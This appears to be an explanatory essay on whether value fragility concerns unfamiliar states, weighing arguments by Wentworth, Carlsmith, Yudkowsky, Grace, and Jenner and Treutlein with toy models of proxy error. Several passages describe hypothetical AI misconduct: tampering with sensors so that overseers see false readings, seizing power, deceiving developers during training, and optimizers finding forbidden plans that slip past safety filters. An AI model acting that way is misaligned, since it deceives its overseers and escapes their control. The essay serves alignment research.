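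## Whether value fragility is a claim about unfamiliar states

The two-epsilon bound implies that a proxy that leads its optimizer to a worthless future must be badly wrong about at least one state. John Wentworth wrote in a comment on Carlsmith's 2024 post that Goodhart problems are failures of generalization, not of approximation. In real cases, he said, an approximation works well within some region but stops being even roughly right far outside it. In his view, an approximation that generalizes well is safe to optimize.

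If Wentworth is right, how precisely a machine has learned human values matters less than what its version of them implies in situations unlike any it has met. The bound proves only that the error is large somewhere, and Wentworth adds that this happens in unfamiliar states. If "unfamiliar" just means "where the proxy is wrong", his claim is true by definition. It says more only if familiarity is defined separately, such as by how probable a state is under the distribution from which the proxy was learned. The claim can then be false. Some of the reward models described earlier, for example, were badly wrong about ordinary computer programs.

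When someone asked how his point changed the post's conclusions, Wentworth said he thought Carlsmith's account of the role of fragility in the case for AI risk mostly held, but the closing discussion of niceness needed larger changes. Carlsmith had suggested that value fragility often fails if the agent in control cares at least somewhat about how things go by other agents' values. Wentworth worried that two agents may have very different ideas of what would satisfy one of them in extreme circumstances.

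Suppose an AI uses nine tenths of a galaxy for paperclips and devotes the rest to human values as it understands them. Many people would consider that a wonderful outcome if the AI understands those values correctly. But if it has mistaken smiling faces for happiness, it will fill the remaining tenth with smiling replicas. Caring a little about human values therefore helps people only if the AI understands those values correctly in states that neither it nor they have seen.

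### Omissions, wrong weights and hidden errors

Yudkowsky imagines a mind without boredom, whose utility function is missing one value. Whether the function's error concerns unfamiliar states depends on how the missing value varied in the cases used to learn the function. Suppose the worth of a life is xy, where x is enjoyment and y is variety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose also that x and y were equal in every life a learner has seen, and that the learner has settled on the proxy x². The proxy gives exactly the right worth for all those lives.

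Suppose an agent can vary the two separately, and more variety slightly lowers the maximum enjoyment, so x can be at most 1 − 0.05y. The agent picks x = 1 and y = 0, which is one superb experience repeated forever. Its true utility is 0, although x = 0.95 and y = 1 would have given 0.95. "Off-distribution error", meaning error outside the range of cases the proxy came from, describes this fault well. A few lives with unequal enjoyment and variety would be enough to distinguish x² from xy, which no number of lives of the original kind could do.

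Ordinary life already provides evidence that variety matters. People have sat through the same film too many times, and a learner trained on ratings of tedious weeks can learn from such experiences. If someone instead writes down human values by hand and forgets boredom, calling the mistake off-distribution doesn't explain it, because no distribution was involved. Checking the list against ordinary life would have exposed the omission.

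Good things also tend to occur together in states that are easy to reach, so the more of them a proxy includes, the harder it should be to raise them all while an omitted one collapses. An omission could therefore be harmless in a weak agent but disastrous in a strong one that has learned to raise the included goods without the omitted one. More capable systems may also learn values more accurately, so it is an open question whether their errors will shrink faster than the amount of error that is safe.

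Wrong trade-offs fit Wentworth's description less well. In the earlier example of a slightly harmful side effect c, the true weight was −0.01 and the proxy's was +0.01. That weight is just as wrong when c is 1 as when c is a million. The loss becomes large in unfamiliar states, but familiar ones already contain evidence of the error. If ratings scatter around true utility with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 1,800 ratings at c = 0 and as many at c = 1 would be enough to detect the proxy's error of 0.02 at two standard errors. Measuring utility more precisely in familiar states would fix this proxy, provided that the same formula holds for larger c.

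Other wrong trade-offs cause harm without leading to an unfamiliar state. The restaurant agent that put too little weight on satisfaction served many meals that hardly anyone enjoyed, as some restaurants already do. On one version of the true utility, this lost 96 percent of the achievable value. The proxy's error was large, as the bound requires.

Wentworth's description is most accurate for errors that familiar cases cannot reveal, such as a spike at one rare state. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, give a more realistic example, in which an AI system tampers with the sensors people use to observe the world so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A reward model trained on human judgements might be about right in most normal situations and still give the tampered situation a high score. Jenner and Treutlein accept the two-epsilon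 bound and conclude that human values are robust to uniformly small changes but fragile to the mistakes they expect, such as confusing the state of the world with what people believe about it.

Even here, the fault may lie in the training signal rather than in generalization. As Jenner and Treutlein point out, people would approve of the false readings, so a system that scores them highly has generalized correctly from a signal that is itself wrong, like the biased ratings discussed earlier. More varied examples would not help unless the judges could see what really happened.

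Yudkowsky has moved towards Wentworth's reading. In a comment quoted in a 2025 essay by Carlsmith, Yudkowsky says that current technology is unlikely to produce the old kind of near miss, an AI that values love and novelty but not music or freedom. He expects training to get some terms of the utility function roughly right on the training distribution, but thinks their maximum outside it will be "way different from where you hoped it would generalize".

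### How many small changes are disastrous

Value fragility can also mean that most small changes to human values are disastrous. If "small" means a uniform error of at most ε, this is false whenever 2ε is less than a disastrous loss, because optimizing any of the changed functions loses at most 2ε, however we count them.

If "small" means a small average error, some small changes are disastrous, but we can't say whether they are common without knowing how likely each kind of change is. The table uses the earlier example of a million plans with true utilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.99, without the overrated plan. Each row describes a way of changing the scores that produces an average error of about 0.0003.

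| Change to the scores | Loss from optimizing the changed scores |
|---|---|
| Every plan's score moves by a random amount of up to 0.00067 | At most 0.0013 |
| 670 plans, picked at random, get a score of 0 | At most 0.0007 |
| 1,000 plans, picked at random, get random scores between 0 and 1 | About 0.5 on average |

In the last row, at least one of the thousand random scores almost certainly exceeds 0.99. The agent picks the plan with the highest random score, so the true utility it gets is that of a plan chosen at random. If nearly all plans were worthless, as Carlsmith's argument about random arrangements of matter supposes, nearly every change of this sort would be disastrous. Even with the same average error, then, people will think values are fragile if they imagine errors as independent accidents and robust if they imagine a small error in every score.

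A prior, which assigns a probability to each possible proxy, would settle the count, but with the simplicity prior that Cross and colleagues considered, the answer depends on the language used to describe functions. One standard version gives a function a probability proportional to 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a reference machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Changing the reference machine can reverse which proxies are more probable.

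Suppose that on machine A the shortest program for the true utility function has 1,000 bits, and that adding a spike at a terrible state takes another 40. The true function is then about a trillion times as likely as the one with the spike. Machine B runs the spiked function when given the single bit 1, and if the input begins with 0, it runs the rest as a program for machine A. On machine B, the spiked function takes one bit and the true one takes 1,001, so the spiked function is about 10³⁰¹ times as likely.

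In many uses of a simplicity prior, this arbitrariness fades as data accumulate, because strong enough evidence outweighs any fixed preference for one function over another. Here it persists, because the two functions agree about every familiar state. Data about those states are equally probable under both functions and so leave their relative odds unchanged. Only evidence that bears on the terrible state could shift those odds.

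Choosing a natural-looking machine doesn't make spikes negligible either. The railway with twenty switches had about a million states, so naming one takes 20 bits. A function with a spike at one particular state might therefore be about a millionth as probable as the same function without it. But the spike could go in any of about a million places, so the spiked functions would together be as probable as the clean one if the instruction to add a spike took no bits. If it takes 10 bits, about one proxy in a thousand has a spike somewhere, and a strong optimizer will find it.

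### Learned faces and learned values

Grace offers evidence about what training produces. To support her comparison between values and faces, she showed eight portraits from a website of computer-generated faces, without selecting the good ones. All of them looked normal, though she says she once saw a face made of neon green goo. She thinks a machine that learned her values as well as these systems have learned faces could plausibly carry them out better than she does.

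She also asks for a concrete example of a utility function close enough to human values for training to produce it, yet disastrous. The machine might have a slightly different concept of justice, or give satisfaction slightly too much weight relative to joy, but more data should reduce such differences. If people also learn their values partly from examples, the differences among people come from a similar process and may be about as large as those between people and the machine.

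Another reason to expect learned concepts to extend well is that language models, as Carlsmith notes, train first on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. Some of these concepts may also correspond to natural divisions in the world, which would make it less surprising that a very different kind of learner picks them up. Carlsmith adds that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks early understanding makes the motivation more likely.

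Sensor tampering is one answer to Grace's request for an example. Jenner and Treutlein also object to the comparison with faces. They say that a face generator imitates its training photographs, as noted earlier, and that people want powerful systems to do better than anyone has before, which leaves no examples to imitate. The obvious way to go further is to search for whatever a learned scoring model rates highest. When researchers do this with a network that recognises faces, the highest-scoring image isn't a face.

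"The most facelike image" can mean the image a generator produces when its random input is set to the most probable value, which is an ordinary human face. It can also mean the result of adjusting an image to raise a recogniser's score as far as possible, which looks strange. Defenders of Grace's comparison say that image generators don't work by maximising a recogniser's score, and that future systems needn't either. But people want a utility function so that they or their machines can choose by it. An agent that picks the possible future with the highest score is also maximising a score, and this kind of search favours states that the function overrates.

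We can't determine from samples what such a search would find. If a generator produced a million faces and all were normal, we could be 95 percent confident that it produces fewer than about three abnormal ones per million. It would be very accurate on average, but we would still know almost nothing about which of all possible images would score highest. Grace's evidence therefore supports trusting a system that proposes the sort of plans good people make, as a quantilizer based on human behaviour would. It gives much less support to maximizing a learned score without limit.

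This weakness may not be specific to machines. A search for the image that most strongly activates a person's face recognition might also produce something grotesque. Carlsmith says it is unclear what such a search would produce in humans, or how human-like the result would seem. He leans towards testing a system by searching for the input it responds to most strongly instead of asking it to name that input, since people don't necessarily know what would taste best to them.

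### When there is no settled answer to get wrong

A person who saw that grotesque image could look again and correct their first judgement by deciding that it isn't a face. In a strange enough future, there may be no better judgement to appeal to. In what Wentworth calls the hard version of the problem, there is no clearly privileged account of what a person's values imply far outside familiar circumstances, even according to that person. The word "error" has no fixed meaning there until someone chooses a standard.

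The usual standard is what the person would endorse after ideal reflection. But if one person's reflection could lead to different conclusions, as Grace suggests, the true utility u is a set of equally valid functions.

The two-epsilon bound can be adapted to this ambiguity. Suppose any two functions in the set differ by at most κ at every reachable state. A proxy within ε of one of them is within ε + κ of all of them, so maximizing it loses at most 2(ε + κ) as measured by any function in the set. If reflection always leads to nearly the same function, κ is small and the ambiguity adds little to the possible loss.

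But κ may be small for ordinary lives and large for strange ones. A person might rate a future consisting of a trillion copies of a single contented mind at 1 after one period of reflection and at 0 after another. Any score a proxy gives this future will then be off by at least a half according to one of the two standards. Better training can't remove this error, because it comes from the disagreement between the two ratings.

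Suppose the alternative is a familiar future that both standards rate at 0.6. An agent that chooses the copies loses nothing under one standard and 0.6 under the other. If it chooses the familiar future, it loses 0.4 under the first standard and nothing under the second. An agent that minimizes its largest possible loss will therefore pick the familiar future, for the same reason that a pessimistic agent avoids options with wide margins of error.

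Even if human values are unsettled about some unfamiliar states, an ordinary person would rate a paperclip maximizer's galaxy of paperclips near zero after any plausible reflection. Jenner and Treutlein also expect that all humans would dislike the sensor tampering if they knew about it. Unsettled values matter more when an outcome is close to what people want. If an AI fills the universe with flourishing minds that live by a slightly different concept of justice, there may be no fact about whether most of the value has been lost.

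If value fragility is a claim about unfamiliar states, disagreement among people is also harder to use as evidence. Jenner and Treutlein think that differences between people's goals are closer to the uniformly small kind, which the bound shows to be safe. Carlsmith observes that the standard theoretical arguments for fragility, including extremal Goodhart, also apply to slight differences between humans. He regards this as a reason either to doubt the arguments or to worry more about humans. People's agreement about everyday cases can't settle the question, because it depends on how far their values diverge in futures none of them has seen.

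### Whether safe behaviour needs values that survive maximization

Carlsmith wrote his 2025 essay shortly before joining the AI developer Anthropic. It is partly a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would cause catastrophe. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the drives will be strange. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that a system whose long-term goals are not exactly right will create a roughly valueless world if it optimizes extremely hard for them.

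Carlsmith denies that safety requires a system whose goals could withstand this. Yudkowsky uses the term "sovereign" for an AI that people could trust to optimize the whole future without correction. Carlsmith thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions, refuse to seize power and accept being shut down, which is roughly what researchers call corrigibility. Such a system needs to recognise certain actions and reject them, and he compares recognising them to telling whether a new picture shows a cat. Current image classifiers get many unfamiliar cats right, even though they don't see cats as people do and specially altered pictures fool them. Finding the most catlike image possible would test their concept of a cat much more severely.

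He makes the same point with an invented concept, "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. Suppose an honest AI is safe partly because it won't lie to gain power. A schmonest AI could be just as safe if the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. Two people's ideas of honesty also differ in odd hypothetical cases, but that gives us no reason to expect one of them to lie whenever something unusual happens.

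Honesty also tends to work as a filter. An honest person rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, rather than seeking the most honest act. Even if a system looked for the most schmonest action, Carlsmith sees no general reason why that action would involve taking over the world. Long-term goals are different because power helps with almost any of them. He concludes that pessimists need to show that corrigibility is fragile, meaning that slightly different criteria that produce identical behaviour in training would probably lead to a catastrophic power grab elsewhere. He has seen no argument for this comparable to those for the fragility of value.

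The comparison with classification is less reassuring when a strong optimizer chooses among the plans that pass the filter, because failure becomes more likely as the number of forbidden plans grows, even if the filter's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system has been told to make as much money as possible, and some forbidden plans would earn more than any permitted one. The filter wrongly passes each of these plans with a probability of one in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that at least one gets through is 0.1 percent with one such plan and about 10 percent with 100, and failure is almost certain with 10,000.

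Carlsmith calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the two biggest obstacles to corrigibility. The other is weighting the prohibitions correctly, since a system will override them if it cares too little about them and may be uselessly cautious if it cares too much. His optimism depends partly on restricting what a system can do, so that few routes to power exist. It is also mainly about systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes people can use to help make later ones safe. He sets aside systems that behave well in training only to deceive their developers, though that possibility worries him a great deal.

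Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent system would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because greater intelligence gives it more options. Carlsmith thinks this could happen but doesn't have to. Developers could increase a system's abilities only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then test and train it at that fixed level before trusting it with more. The system would still eventually meet its first real opportunity to go rogue, which would differ from training in at least one respect. He thinks researchers can partly answer by experiment how large that difference has to be and how well learned motives carry across it. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on favourable answers, and wants people to use early systems to help find methods that don't rely on strange motives.
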